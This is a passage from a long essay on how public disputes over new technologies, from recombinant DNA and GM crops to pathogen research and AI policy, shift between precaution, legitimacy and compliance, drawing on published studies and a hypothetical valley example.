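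Some campaigners did try to start such a conflict. The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that had opposed genetically modified crops, called in 2003 for a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Three years later, Germans who had used a bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano complained of breathing difficulties, and several went to hospital. Activists called for an immediate worldwide moratorium, and newspapers in several countries reported the call on their front pages. The German government then announced that the product contained no nanotechnology.

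Marchant and colleagues observe that interest in the incident, including the injured customers, quickly faded. They take this as evidence of a double standard, since the injuries were the same whatever had caused them. It also shows how much a dispute over precaution depends on which technology is blamed. The early recombinant DNA experiments had caused no known injuries. The cleaner had hurt people, but once it no longer counted as nanotechnology, it was treated as an ordinary faulty product.

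Torgersen and Schmidt report that critics of nanotechnology never mobilised large numbers of people, apart from occasional demonstrations, mostly in France. Synthetic biology had a similar reception. In 2012 more than a hundred organisations, including the ETC Group and Friends of the Earth, called for a moratorium on releasing and selling synthetic organisms. But the *New York Times* published only about three substantial articles a year on the subject (32 between January 2005 and July 2015), far fewer than it had published on plant biotechnology around 2000.

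Torgersen and Schmidt argue that the older technology people choose for comparison, the "comparator", shapes the debate about a new one. Almost nobody can picture the effects of a technology that has few products, so people think of one they know and adopt the frame of the older debate along with it.

Synthetic biology could plausibly be compared with modified crops, nanotechnology or computing. People who compare it with modified crops see a source of conflict, ask about risk and expect companies to seize control of natural resources. Those who compare it with nanotechnology see progress that needs responsible management, and leave the risks to specialists. Those who compare it with computing see a clever and useful gadget. The choice of comparison is partly strategic. Many of the field's founders came from computing and talked about circuits, devices and open-source parts, whereas the ETC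 Group called the field "extreme genetic engineering".

Some of the evidence in the same essay counts against a strong version of this argument. A comparator may help to shape a dispute, but it does not seem able to start one. German and Austrian newspapers treated synthetic biology as a new form of biotechnology and repeated familiar concerns about risk and morality, yet hopes of benefit still prevailed. Campaigners offered the most alarming comparator available, but few large organisations took it up. Torgersen and Schmidt mention two other possible reasons for the calm: synthetic biology had not yet affected food, and earlier campaigns had already used up the frightening scenarios.

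Governments had also worked to prevent conflict. The European Commission spent €3.5 billion on nanotechnology research in a single funding programme and adopted a code of conduct after a public hearing. Organisers across Europe invited citizens to discuss the subject. Torgersen and Schmidt call it "speculative" whether any of this explains the lack of conflict. They also note that officials wanted these events to create a lively public debate without controversy, even though controversy is usually what makes people join a debate.

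Bauer and Bogner (2020), in *Let's (not) talk about synthetic biology*, examined later discussions of this sort, organised as part of a European research project. Ethics, risk and economics were less dominant than in earlier debates about biotechnology, and synthetic biology's contribution to social progress was more prominent. When participants did discuss ethics or risk, they often made general remarks that could apply to any new technology. This fits the comparison with nanotechnology, although people who accept an invitation to such an event may talk differently than they would in a dispute they started themselves.

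These two fields lack the first stage of the claimed sequence, a mass public dispute. Specialists and a few campaign groups argued over precaution, and governments went straight to asking how to manage the technologies. If arguments about nanotechnology are mainly regulatory today, they did not develop from an earlier mass dispute.

### Ten years of British discussion

The quiet over nanotechnology did not mean that the public and the experts agreed. *Science to the rescue or contingent progress?* (Smallman, 2017) compared three sets of British documents, mostly from 2002 to 2012, on subjects including nanotechnology, synthetic biology, modified crops, stem cells and hybrid embryos. The sets were 18 reports of discussions among members of the public, most of them sponsored by the government, 12 reports by scientific experts, and 11 policy documents, mainly government responses.

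A computer program cut the text into short segments and repeatedly divided them into groups whose vocabulary differed as much as possible. Smallman then read each group's typical words and sentences and labelled it. An advantage of this procedure is that nobody chooses the topics beforehand, but the labels are still one researcher's interpretation.

The public reports divided by type of technology. One group, with 17.8 per cent of the text, covered the moral limits of work on human embryos and on mixtures of human and animal material. Another, with 17.6 per cent, covered worries that engineered crops and organisms would take society in a direction it did not want. People were not hostile to science in general, and they especially welcomed medical uses, but they treated benefits, risks and moral problems as parts of a single issue.

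The experts wrote about social and ethical issues separately, in a group that made up 17.2 per cent of the text, and treated them as public concerns that further research or dialogue could address. The text of the policy documents fell into four groups: the regulation of embryo research (29.2 per cent), the management of risk while keeping Britain's international lead (29.1 per cent), support for turning research into products (25.1 per cent), and safety and consumer choice in modified crops (16.7 per cent).

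Hybrid embryos, which combine human and animal material, are the clearest example of the difference between public and policy concerns. Members of the public asked whether scientists had any moral right to make them. Policy documents focused on whether the law counted such an embryo as human, which determined whether the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority or the Home Office would be responsible for it. Both questions are reasonable, but answering the legal one does not resolve the moral one.

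These documents come from the same country and the same years, so the maturity of the technologies can't explain the contrast. It shows how a change of sources could be mistaken for a shift from legitimacy to effectiveness. Some of the contrast must come from the type of document, since organisers had invited the public to talk broadly, while a government has to state in its response what it will do. Smallman also acknowledges that the reports are edited accounts of what people said. The study pools a decade of documents, so it cannot show whether either side's arguments changed over time.

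### Research on dangerous pathogens: precaution returns

In gain-of-function research, biologists give an organism new or stronger properties. The disputes are about work that makes a virus or bacterium more dangerous. American policy on this work has tightened, loosened and tightened again, and most of these changes came when oversight already existed.

*Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) traces the present phase to 2005, when scientists published a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. By 2007 a federal advisory board had set out seven categories of research that needed special attention because others might misuse the results. In 2012 two teams reported altering bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between mammals. The teams said the work would help protect public health, while critics replied that it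 created the danger it was meant to prevent. A moratorium on research followed, along with restrictions on publication that lasted only a few months.

Two years later, in October 2014, NIH, the US medical research agency that had written the recombinant DNA rules, paused funding for such experiments while it worked out how to review proposals. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the government published a framework for reviewing them. The Verge Today (2017) quotes the agency's director, Francis Collins, as saying that the research was important for developing countermeasures. The same article reports that government laboratories had mishandled anthrax, bird flu, Ebola and smallpox. Up to that point, the sequence resembled that of recombinant DNA after 1974, with a halt, a set of rules and a return to work.

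In 2024 the government combined its oversight of potentially dangerous pathogen research in a single policy, and in January 2025 NIH announced how it would apply that policy. On 5 May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order on the safety of biological research. The following month, NIH told researchers that it would terminate funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in certain foreign countries and suspend it everywhere else until a new policy was in place. The likeliest trigger, mentioned in the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'*, is that some people blame such experiments for the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic's origin remains in dispute, but a suspicion that nobody can rule out is enough to revive a dispute over precaution.

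The new policy, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the one from 2024 and forbids federal funding for experiments that meet its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's director presented it as the first explicit prohibition of such research in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Work that might meet the definition can still be funded, but only after review by an independent body. The earlier rules relied mainly on lists of particular pathogens, while the new ones can apply to any biological agent, according to the law-firm summary in Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

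This prohibition also creates many new ways to be accused of breaking a rule. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) requires scientists to state in writing whether a proposal falls under the definitions. If funded work unexpectedly crosses the line, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to a quarter of all statements that a project is harmless, and a scientist who fails to recognise and report a violation can lose federal funding for up to five years. Precaution and compliance have therefore grown together here, and compliance has not displaced precaution.

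Disputes over effectiveness began within weeks. Even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that vague wording will make the rules confusing, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' notice *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Infectious disease specialists warn in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the restrictions could weaken preparations for future outbreaks. In *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the research organisation RAND recommends objective criteria for deciding what counts as dangerous.

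The 2025 suspension stays in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and established the reviews. The policy gives them 180 days, which would end in mid-January 2027, although Mondaq's summary says 120 days and Infection Control Today reports an expected start date of mid-November 2026. The policy does not prohibit privately funded research, and the government acknowledges that a ban would require new legislation. Critics of the recombinant DNA guidelines complained of the same gap in the 1970s. NIH is seeking comment on a plan to replace those guidelines with a policy for all biological hazards, which would reduce the burden on low-risk work, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026).

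Operating experience has done little to settle this dispute, perhaps because years without an accident are weak evidence against a rare one. Suppose thirty laboratories do such work for ten years without causing a pandemic. By the rule used earlier for collapsing roofs, that record is still compatible with a rate of about 1 pandemic per 100 laboratory-years. A rate that low would be reassuring for minor spills but not for pandemics. It can take decades of safe operation to ease fears of a rare catastrophe, and one suspected accident can revive them.

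### The disputes that nobody studies

Scholars have written about all of these technologies because somebody expected them to cause trouble. Researchers tend to study famous controversies, and they find little to examine in a technology that people simply bought and used. Torgersen and Schmidt mention that many technologies came into use mainly on the promise of economic gain, and that an economic frame prevails almost by default when a technology is uncontroversial. Nobody knows how many such cases there are, but if they are common, most technologies may never go through the first half of the claimed sequence.

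Selecting technologies because they had early disputes can also create the appearance of a shift where none exists. If each of 100 technologies has a 20 per cent chance of a major dispute over legitimacy in its first decade and, independently, the same chance in its third, then on average 20 will have an early dispute and 20 a late one. But only 4 of the 20 with an early dispute will, on average, also have a late one, so a study of those 20 alone would make disputes over legitimacy appear to decline with age.

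A historian who studies the 20 famous early controversies will find that only 4 continue later, and may conclude that fundamental objections fade by 80 per cent as technologies mature. Her sample leaves out the 16 other late disputes, which involve technologies that drew little controversy at first, such as nuclear power. With those included, the total would still be 20. Any set of cases chosen because they were controversial early will tend to show a decline, just as patients who see a doctor on their worst day tend to feel better a week later.

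Selecting technologies that are controversial today can create the opposite bias, because it includes old ones such as nuclear power and modified crops but misses those whose early disputes died out. Nanotechnology is a partial exception to both biases, because social scientists began studying it before they knew whether it would become controversial. A better test would draw technologies at random from a list made for another purpose, such as patent classes, and follow them all for the same number of years.

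### The courses compared

No study of these cases appears to have counted claims by the four kinds of dispute, so the entries below are judgements based on the histories. "Dominant" means most prominent in the surviving public record.

| Technology | First dominant dispute | Later dispute | Reversal, and its trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, United States | Precaution, from 1974 | Effectiveness of the guidelines | Precaution about misuse returned after the anthrax letters of 2001 |
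| Modified crops, United States | Little public dispute; specialists argued over precaution and regulation | Compliance and effectiveness, from 2000 | Critics tried to reopen the basic policy after StarLink, with little success |
| Modified crops, Europe | Precaution, written into law in 1990 | Precaution and legitimacy, from 1996 | The dispute widened after the BSE scandal and the arrival of modified soybeans |
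| In-vitro fertilisation, Britain | Legitimacy, from 1978 | Compliance and effectiveness under the 1990 Act | Legitimacy returned in part with hybrid embryos and with longer embryo culture |
| Nuclear power, United States | Little dispute; official enthusiasm in the 1950s | Precaution and legitimacy, from the late 1960s | The whole course ran against the claimed order; new venues opened before Three Mile Island |
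| Nanotechnology | Precaution, among specialists and a few campaigners | Management of risk, with little public dispute | A brief call for a moratorium in 2006, after the Magic Nano injuries |
| Synthetic biology | Precaution and ethics, among specialists and a few campaigners | General discussion of responsible development | None on a large scale; a call for a moratorium in 2012 did not spread |
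| Research on dangerous pathogens, United States | Precaution, from 2005 | Effectiveness of review, after 2017 | Precaution returned in 2025, after suspicions about the origin of COVID-19 |

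## Does a turn to compliance mean that the objections were answered?

When a dispute turns to compliance, as the British dispute over IVF partly did after 1990, the older objections become less prominent. This does not show that anyone answered them, because people also stop raising objections for other reasons.

Suppose that ten years after the valley set its limit of 200 litres, nobody at the Roof Water Office's hearings still says that the air belongs to everybody. The objection may have been answered, either by evidence, if the farmers have watched their rain gauges and decided that the roofs do no harm, or by a rule, if they have come to see the limit as a fair way of sharing the air. The office may have excluded the objection, if the chairman accepts only complaints about litres per day and cuts off anyone who mentions ownership. Or the farmers may be free to say anything but have given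 up and stay at home because they have lost so many votes.

| Reading | What objectors believe | Their access to decisions | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | The objection no longer holds, or the rule meets it | Open, though they may see little need to use it | They ask what went wrong; the old objection returns only if the accident undermines the answer |
| Excluded | What they always believed | Closed, or open only to claims in approved terms | The old objection returns at once, even if the accident has little to do with it |
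| Gave up | What they always believed, but they expect to lose | Open and little used | They return if the accident makes winning look possible |

An opinion poll could identify the farmers who were persuaded, but it couldn't distinguish those who were excluded from those who were discouraged, because both groups still object. Distinguishing them requires a record of who tried to speak and what happened. Exclusion can also lead to discouragement, since a farmer whom the chairman has repeatedly cut off may stop coming to hearings.

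### The case against Asilomar's agenda

Critics' fullest argument that objections were excluded concerns the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under graded containment. They think it lacked the kind of debate that took place in 1971 at a summer school in Erice, Sicily, where Paul Berg described his planned experiments. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, repeats the journalist John Lear's account of the evening discussion. According to Lear, about eighty people argued until midnight over whether anyone should do such experiments at all, and Berg, who would have preferred to discuss health hazards, hardly got a chance to speak. Cobb found two factual errors in what Lear wrote about another guest, Francis Crick, so the details may not be reliable. Berg was later a chief organiser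 of Asilomar, where the discussion was about health hazards.

Berg seems to have largely chosen the participants himself, though Cobb notes that nobody has studied how they were selected. The law professor Harold Green, in *The Law-Science Interface in Public Policy Decisionmaking*, recalls being one of five nonscientists invited. Science for the People, a left-wing group that opposed genetic engineering, submitted a document but had nobody there. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, claimed that most people read the document and threw it away. Jonathan King, a member of the group, said that sending one left-winger to a conference of 150 would have been "a set-up". His remark suggests that some critics stayed away from a meeting they expected to lose, which makes it hard to say whether the group was excluded or chose not to attend.

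The agenda was narrower still. David Baltimore, speaking for the organisers at the start, called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" and then said the conference would not discuss that use. The agenda also excluded human genetic engineering. The historian Charles Weiner, whom the campaign site GMWatch quotes, says the conference dealt with the safety of the new tools, "the means, not the ends".

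Wain-Hobson's *Spineless. Again* quotes an email from Susan Wright, the historian who described American policy in these years as the dismantling of controls. In it, she calls the conference inherently political. She argues that its purpose was to support a decision already taken, that NIH would develop voluntary safety controls, so the organisers had to keep out the most fundamental questions about military, industrial and medical uses. Wright belongs to Biosafety Now, the campaign group that published the essay, but she had reached similar conclusions in a long archival history of the subject.

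*CRISPR Democracy* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2015), by Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut, describes how the narrowing worked. People outside the conference wanted to know which uses of genetic engineering were acceptable, who would profit and who would decide. The participants asked how likely an altered bacterium was to escape and what would stop it. Only biologists could answer that, so everybody else had to defer to them. Because the participants had defined the problem as escape alone, containment looked like a complete solution. When members of the public kept asking the larger questions, experts could treat them as having misunderstood the science. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

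Brandt also notes the irony that, by the late 1970s, molecular biologists were accusing worried citizens of confusing science with fiction when they repeated what eminent scientists had predicted in the 1960s.

Critics also claim the narrowing backfired. Jasanoff and colleagues interpret the later conflict over modified crops as citizens around the world reopening everything that Asilomar left out, including patents, ecology and the fate of farmers. Hurlbut wrote in 2025, in an article excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that scientific self-regulation may win acquiescence for a while but has "engendered reactive distrust".

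The records support the charge that the organisers removed topics on purpose. The claim that keeping questions out leads to revolt is much weaker. The fiercest dispute over modified crops came in Europe, where governments had consulted environmental, consumer and labour groups early, rather than in the United States, whose agencies refused to consider social and economic effects. Defenders of the claim could reply that Europeans were free to speak but that regulators couldn't act on most of what they said.

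### Moral objections in the language of risk

The European process for approving crops lends that reply some support. Van Zwanenberg explains in *The Unravelling of Technocratic Orthodoxy* that regulators in the early 1990s had to look for adverse effects of each crop on health and the environment, but did not assess whether anybody needed the crop.

British regulators interpreted even the phrase "adverse effects" narrowly. When Britain proposed to approve a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape, Denmark and Austria objected that farmers might spray more herbicide and that the crop might breed with wild relatives to produce resistant weeds. British regulators agreed that both could happen. They set aside the extra spraying because farmers' practices, not the plant, would cause it, and they classed the weeds as an "agricultural problem". Denmark, which relied on groundwater for drinking and was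 trying to keep farm chemicals out of it, disagreed. The governments could have agreed on every fact and still disagreed about whether there was a harm. The European Commission overruled the objections.

Regulators could not consider some concerns, such as the Italian parliament's worries about dependence on multinational companies and the loss of traditional crop varieties. A country could lawfully prohibit an approved crop only by pointing to new scientific information about a risk, so a government that disliked the seed companies had a strong reason to find one. In the 2000s Germany, France, Austria and Italy banned crops that the Commission had approved. The European Food Safety Authority judged their evidence insufficient and the Commission ruled the bans illegal, but none of the four countries gave way.

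Moral and political objections are said to survive as claims about risk, which is how Bogner and Torgersen explained European unease about genetically modified food. When scientists refute one risk, the objector looks for another. In British debates on embryo research, by contrast, Parliament admitted moral arguments and objectors made them openly. But the difference may arise because embryo research and modified maize trouble people in different ways.

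The diagnosis is also too easy to apply, because someone sincerely worried about safety will raise a second risk after scientists rule out the first, just as someone with a hidden moral objection would. Van Zwanenberg attributes the national bans to disagreement over which effects count as adverse and how much evidence is enough. Those questions are partly political, but the people who raised them were not necessarily disguising anything.

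Officials may also believe they have answered an objection when they have only applied a stricter standard to it. In the late 1990s a laboratory study reported that lacewing larvae, which eat crop pests, died more often when they fed on caterpillars raised on insect-resistant maize. British advisers replied that larvae in the field would have a more varied diet. Their reply was reasonable, but critics pointed out that regulators routinely accepted laboratory studies that found no harm.

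### When the paperwork is in order

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, raised a different problem in *The Audit Society* (1997). During the 1980s and 1990s auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. An auditor can't watch a hospital treat every patient, so she checks whether it has a system for monitoring its own work and whether the records are complete. Managers learn to produce such records. The auditor can then confirm that the paperwork exists without anyone finding out whether the patients are better off. Power also noticed that when an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually respond by demanding more audits.

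In the valley, the inspectors might check that each of 5,000 roof owners keeps a signed log of litres drawn. If every log is complete, the compliance rate is 100 per cent, even if half the meters are broken or the farmers' ponds are dry. A company can therefore win every dispute about compliance without anyone asking whether the rules are effective.

Ben Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, finds something similar in digital companies. He cites an ethnography of ethics work in Silicon Valley which found that showing a company took ethics seriously mattered more than changing its products. Green adds that these efforts focus on how to build technology better and leave out whether to build it.

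Checking paperwork can sometimes be a good way to check outcomes, though. In the British fertility clinics whose consent records were faulty, a person's status as a legal parent depended on the form, so checking the form showed whether that person was legally protected. The American policy of July 2026 on dangerous pathogens lets reviewers audit scientists' statements that their projects are harmless. Whether these audits test the actual danger depends largely on whether the auditors examine the planned experiment or only the statement.

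### In defence of a narrow agenda

In the final session at Asilomar, Baltimore explained that the organisers had made "a conscious decision" to omit a statement on weapons because the participants were split. Some had told the organisers at length that the matter was philosophical and concerned the right to free inquiry. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg opposed both the pause in research and any declaration. Cobb suggests that if the immunologist Niels Jerne, whom Berg had invited to help organise the conference, had come and taken their side, he might have undermined the agreement. With opinion so divided, a quarrel over weapons could have left the biologists with no containment rules.

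A much broader meeting took place at Asilomar in February 2025. According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, 300 people from six continents, including lawyers, conservationists and bioethicists, spent four days discussing the future of biotechnology. Wain-Hobson, commenting on a report in *Science*, says the participants agreed to draw red lines around biological weapons and "mirror life" (bacteria built from mirror images of natural molecules). They reached no consensus on dangerous pathogens, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells or the use of engineered bacteria on farms. Richard Roberts, a Nobel laureate who had also attended in 1975, was disappointed by the lack of a clear agenda.

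That is weaker evidence for a narrow agenda than it looks, because the broad meeting did agree on weapons, the subject that had seemed too divisive in 1975. An international treaty had been in place for fifty years, which presumably made agreement easier. Wain-Hobson, who campaigns against research that makes viruses more dangerous, attributes the silence about pathogens to scientists' deference to NIH and fear for their funding, not to the breadth of the programme.

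Berg defended Asilomar in 2008, writing that it had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". The record supports him on accidents with the usual laboratory bacteria. Jasanoff and colleagues object that he assumes a right to push research to its limits and treats health as the only reason for restraint. They are right about the assumption, but people who opposed the research because they feared an epidemic did get an answer.

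Defenders can also say that some questions were premature. During the congressional debate that followed Asilomar, the biologist Ethan Signer warned on American public television that recombinant DNA could lead to "genetic engineering of people". Nobody could edit the genes of a human embryo then. In March 2015, once a cheap and precise method of gene editing had made this possible, Berg and Baltimore, who had helped keep the subject off the agenda, joined a call for a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome. By then, however, some researchers had already begun experiments on human embryos, and leading biologists were again among the first to define the problem.

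The last reply is that a modest rule which people obey may protect them better than an ambitious discussion. European pesticide law is a fair test, because it made regulators ask many of the questions that critics of narrow risk assessment wanted them to ask. Laws in force since 2011 require regulators to prohibit substances with certain dangerous properties without first estimating people's exposure to them. Regulators must also compare pesticides with safer alternatives, including non-chemical methods, and promote such methods on farms. Van Zwanenberg reports that by 2019 the prohibition had removed one active ingredient, the comparisons had replaced none, and total pesticide use had risen.

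Recombinant DNA research had enforceable containment rules within about a year and a half of Asilomar, at least in federally funded laboratories. Van Zwanenberg attributes the disappointing record on pesticides to resistance from industry and several governments rather than to the breadth of the questions. Even so, a broad law gave those opponents more to argue about, including what many of its objectives meant.

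### One objection, from 1975 to 2026

The fear that somebody would use recombinant DNA to make weapons is documented well enough to test these arguments. A working group that included Richard Novick, a microbiologist who campaigned against biological weapons, finished a report for the Asilomar conference just before it began. The group said that military applications were perhaps the greatest hazard of altering microbes, and asked for an international treaty to prohibit making altered microbes for any military purpose. It wanted this in the conference's final declaration.

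Tapes of the last session, which Wright studied, record participants repeatedly trying to add that nobody should perform certain experiments under any circumstances. Berg and Baltimore resisted. Berg then proposed a sentence saying that some experiments should not be done with "the type of containment available today", and all but a few participants accepted it. In this case, at least, a political objection turned into a technical one. Novick's group had objected to a purpose, but the problem named in Berg's sentence was inadequate containment, which better laboratories could fix.

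The usual justification for excluding weapons from the Asilomar discussions is that they already had a separate venue. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers gave the convention as their reason for excluding weapons, and calls this a pretence.

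The documents in Cobb suggest that the reason may have come later. Shortly after the conference, Baltimore told his fellow organisers that he had said at a meeting that an international treaty would be a good idea. An official from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then called to tell him that the 1972 convention already covered new biological weapons. Baltimore was therefore probably not relying on the convention in February, although other organisers may have known more.

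The objection nevertheless got a formal answer in 1980, when the countries that had joined the convention agreed that it outlaws weapons made with recombinant DNA. This was close to what Novick's group had requested, and it took five years. When the NIH committee declined in 1982 to add its own ban, it could point to an existing rule.

But the rule did not work. The Soviet Union, which had signed the convention, had started a secret programme to develop weapons with recombinant DNA before Asilomar. The convention has no inspectorate, so other countries had little means of proving a violation. Still, the Soviet programme makes it hard to blame Asilomar for much, because a sentence in a declaration by biologists would not have stopped a government that was prepared to break a treaty.

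Since the anthrax letters of 2001, the argument has spread from weapons programmes to civilian laboratories. Wain-Hobson argues that bird flu viruses altered for research are indistinguishable from weapons agents, whatever their makers intend. The July 2026 American ban on funding the most dangerous experiments covers civilian science, which Novick's group had not asked anyone to restrict.

The objection about weapons was excluded at Asilomar, but the people who raised it had neither lost all access nor given up. They later found other venues and obtained a rule. Defenders of Asilomar are wrong to treat that rule as an answer to the objection, because it settled only what governments were allowed to do, and the original fear was about what they would do.

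### Evidence that could decide

Surveys would help most with the question of belief, but only if they followed the same people. Opposition can fall without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 60 per cent of the valley's inhabitants object to the roofs, and over the next twenty years a third of the inhabitants, objectors and others alike, die or move away and are replaced by newcomers who don't object. Opposition falls to 40 per cent, just as it would if a third of the original objectors had changed their minds. The European surveys on stem-cell research can't separate these explanations because they questioned new samples each time. An interviewer would have to go back to the original objectors and ask those who had gone quiet whether they had changed their minds, met a refusal or decided it was hopeless.

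For Asilomar, the tapes and the organisers' letters already show that the exclusion was deliberate, but they reveal much less about what the critics came to believe later. The papers of Science for the People might reveal more, as might citizens' letters to the Cambridge city council in the 1970s and to NIH over the following decade. Agencies' files could also show how many public comments officials set aside as outside their remit, and whether people stopped sending such comments.

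European crop policy offers a sharper test of the claim that people disguise other objections as concerns about risk. Until 2015 a government needed evidence of a risk to ban an authorised crop, but since then it has not needed such evidence. If ministers had been using risk as a cover, they should then have begun to speak more openly about ownership, tradition and unnaturalness. Continuing to talk mainly about safety would suggest that their concern about it was probably sincere.

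## What do studies of AI policy texts show?

Several research groups have analysed collections of documents about AI policy. Two of their studies describe a move from ethical principles to enforcement that closely resembles the later part of the claimed shift. The strength of this evidence depends on which documents the researchers chose.

### European texts before and after the AI Act

*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) examined eight European Union documents. Four were advisory texts from 2019 and 2020 by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, including the group's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The other four, from 2024 and 2025, were the AI Act (the EU's main law on AI), two sets of Commission guidelines on applying it, and a code of practice for developers of general-purpose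 models.

The researchers used topic modelling, which sorts text by subject. As in Smallman's study of British documents, a computer formed the groups and people then named them. Smallman's program compared vocabulary, but this one turned each sentence into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and grouped sentences whose numbers were close. In the valley's records, it would probably put "owners shall record the litres drawn" and "every roof needs a meter" in one group, and "the air belongs to everybody" in another.

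The program produced 227 groups. About 14 per cent made too little sense to interpret, and the researchers derived 100 themes from the rest. As a check, a legal researcher coded the AI Act and the ethics guidelines by hand.

In the earlier documents, the main themes were ethical AI, data governance and risks, especially to vulnerable groups. In the later ones, they were enforcement, documentation, risk assessment and the roles of the companies that develop, supply and use an AI system. Risk and data protection stayed prominent throughout. The environmental impact of AI and its effect on the future of work became less prominent, but both were among the ten least common themes overall, so a small change in the number of sentences about them could account for the decline.

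In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) added five documents to eight from the EU. The five came from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the United Nations and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. A legal researcher coded six of the 13 documents by hand and found 75 distinct concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six.

The researchers again found that the EU texts shifted towards enforcement, risk classification and technical compliance, which they call a "regulatory turn". Accountability, a core principle for the expert group, appeared less often in the later texts. But both studies used the same EU documents, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

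Golpayegani and colleagues report no similar turn in the other bodies' documents, whose common topics include human rights, sustainable development and global cooperation. The Council of Europe opened its treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, a month after the AI Act came into force. The treaty's main concepts were human rights, democracy, the rule of law, human oversight and gender equality, whereas the list for the Act began with risk. (One passage in the study names a UN report as the sixth hand-coded document, but the results are for the treaty.) The treaty is addressed to governments and the Act also binds companies, so the difference suggests that a document's vocabulary depends on its intended readers as well as its date.

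Even at face value, the European results match only the second half of the claimed shift, because the expert group had already accepted that people would use AI. And compliance was already a key theme in the group's 2019 ethics guidelines.

### One company's vocabulary

Following a single author avoids some of these problems. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) examines the public language of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, from December 2015 to July 2025. It groups related words into 75 concepts and counts each concept by year in 424 articles from the company's website and 180 research publications. Some of the website counts are below.

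| Term | 2017 | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 16 | 121 | 24 | 384 | 687 |
| Risk | 0 | 19 | 12 | 203 | 386 |
| Policy | 143 | 27 | 11 | 92 | 122 |
| Governance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 18 |
| Ethics | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 7 |

The researchers didn't adjust the counts for how much OpenAI published each year. Each term's share of the combined count for the nine terms they followed most closely gives a rough idea of the mix. "Safe" and "safety" made up 63 per cent of that total in 2019, 39 per cent in 2021 and 51 per cent in 2024, so their share had no clear trend even though their count rose sharply. The share for "risk" rose steadily, from 10 to 19 to 28 per cent.

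Some words also changed meaning. OpenAI's use of "policy" peaked in 2017, when the company used the word in its reinforcement learning sense. In reinforcement learning, a method of training software through rewards, a policy is the rule a program uses to choose its next action. Later, OpenAI often used the word in phrases such as "usage policy" and "policy proposals". A researcher who searched for "policy" without checking its meaning would wrongly conclude that the company was most interested in regulation in 2017.

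The use of "safety" changed more gradually. In 2019 it often referred to Safety Gym, a set of software environments for testing how programs learn. By 2023 and 2024 it appeared in phrases about risk, governance and the company's safety and security committee.

Words related to ethics appeared in only 16 of the 424 articles. The article that used them most announced the appointment of a compliance officer whose previous job title had included "ethics". Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, and that its language is "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to improve a reputation. The counts alone are weak evidence for either conclusion. No website article mentioned ethics before 2019, so there was little to absorb, and a company that hardly used the word can't have relied on it much for its reputation. It may have relied on "safety" instead, but word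 counts can't establish a motive.

OpenAI's language moved towards rules and safeguards, which is consistent with the claimed shift. But a company is unlikely to argue that nobody should build its products, so OpenAI's website can't show whether other people have stopped making that argument.

### Hearings and state committees

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach coded short passages and looked for assumptions that industry witnesses and senators shared. Three recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies have to lead it to protect American values.

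The second assumption affected what the senators thought they could do. At the second hearing, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, mentioned that some experts wanted to pause AI development. "I don't think it's going to happen," he said, and compared the situation to a gold rush. His reply left open whether a pause should happen. Two of that day's three witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a public call for a six-month pause.

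Leach gives representative quotations but no counts, so readers can't tell how much of the testimony rested on these assumptions. Leach also doesn't compare the earlier hearings with the later ones. Leach writes as a critic of the industry and describes the participants as overwhelmingly from it, but gives inconsistent numbers, counting sixteen participants in one passage, ten of them from industry, and 21 people who testified in another.

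Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 American states had set up committees on AI, and analysed the reports of the 18 that had published one, nearly all between 2023 and 2025. They scored each report 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it discussed the benefits of AI in each of nine areas, such as health and education, and did the same for the risks. An area could therefore score at most 36 for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No report mentioned a risk to agriculture.

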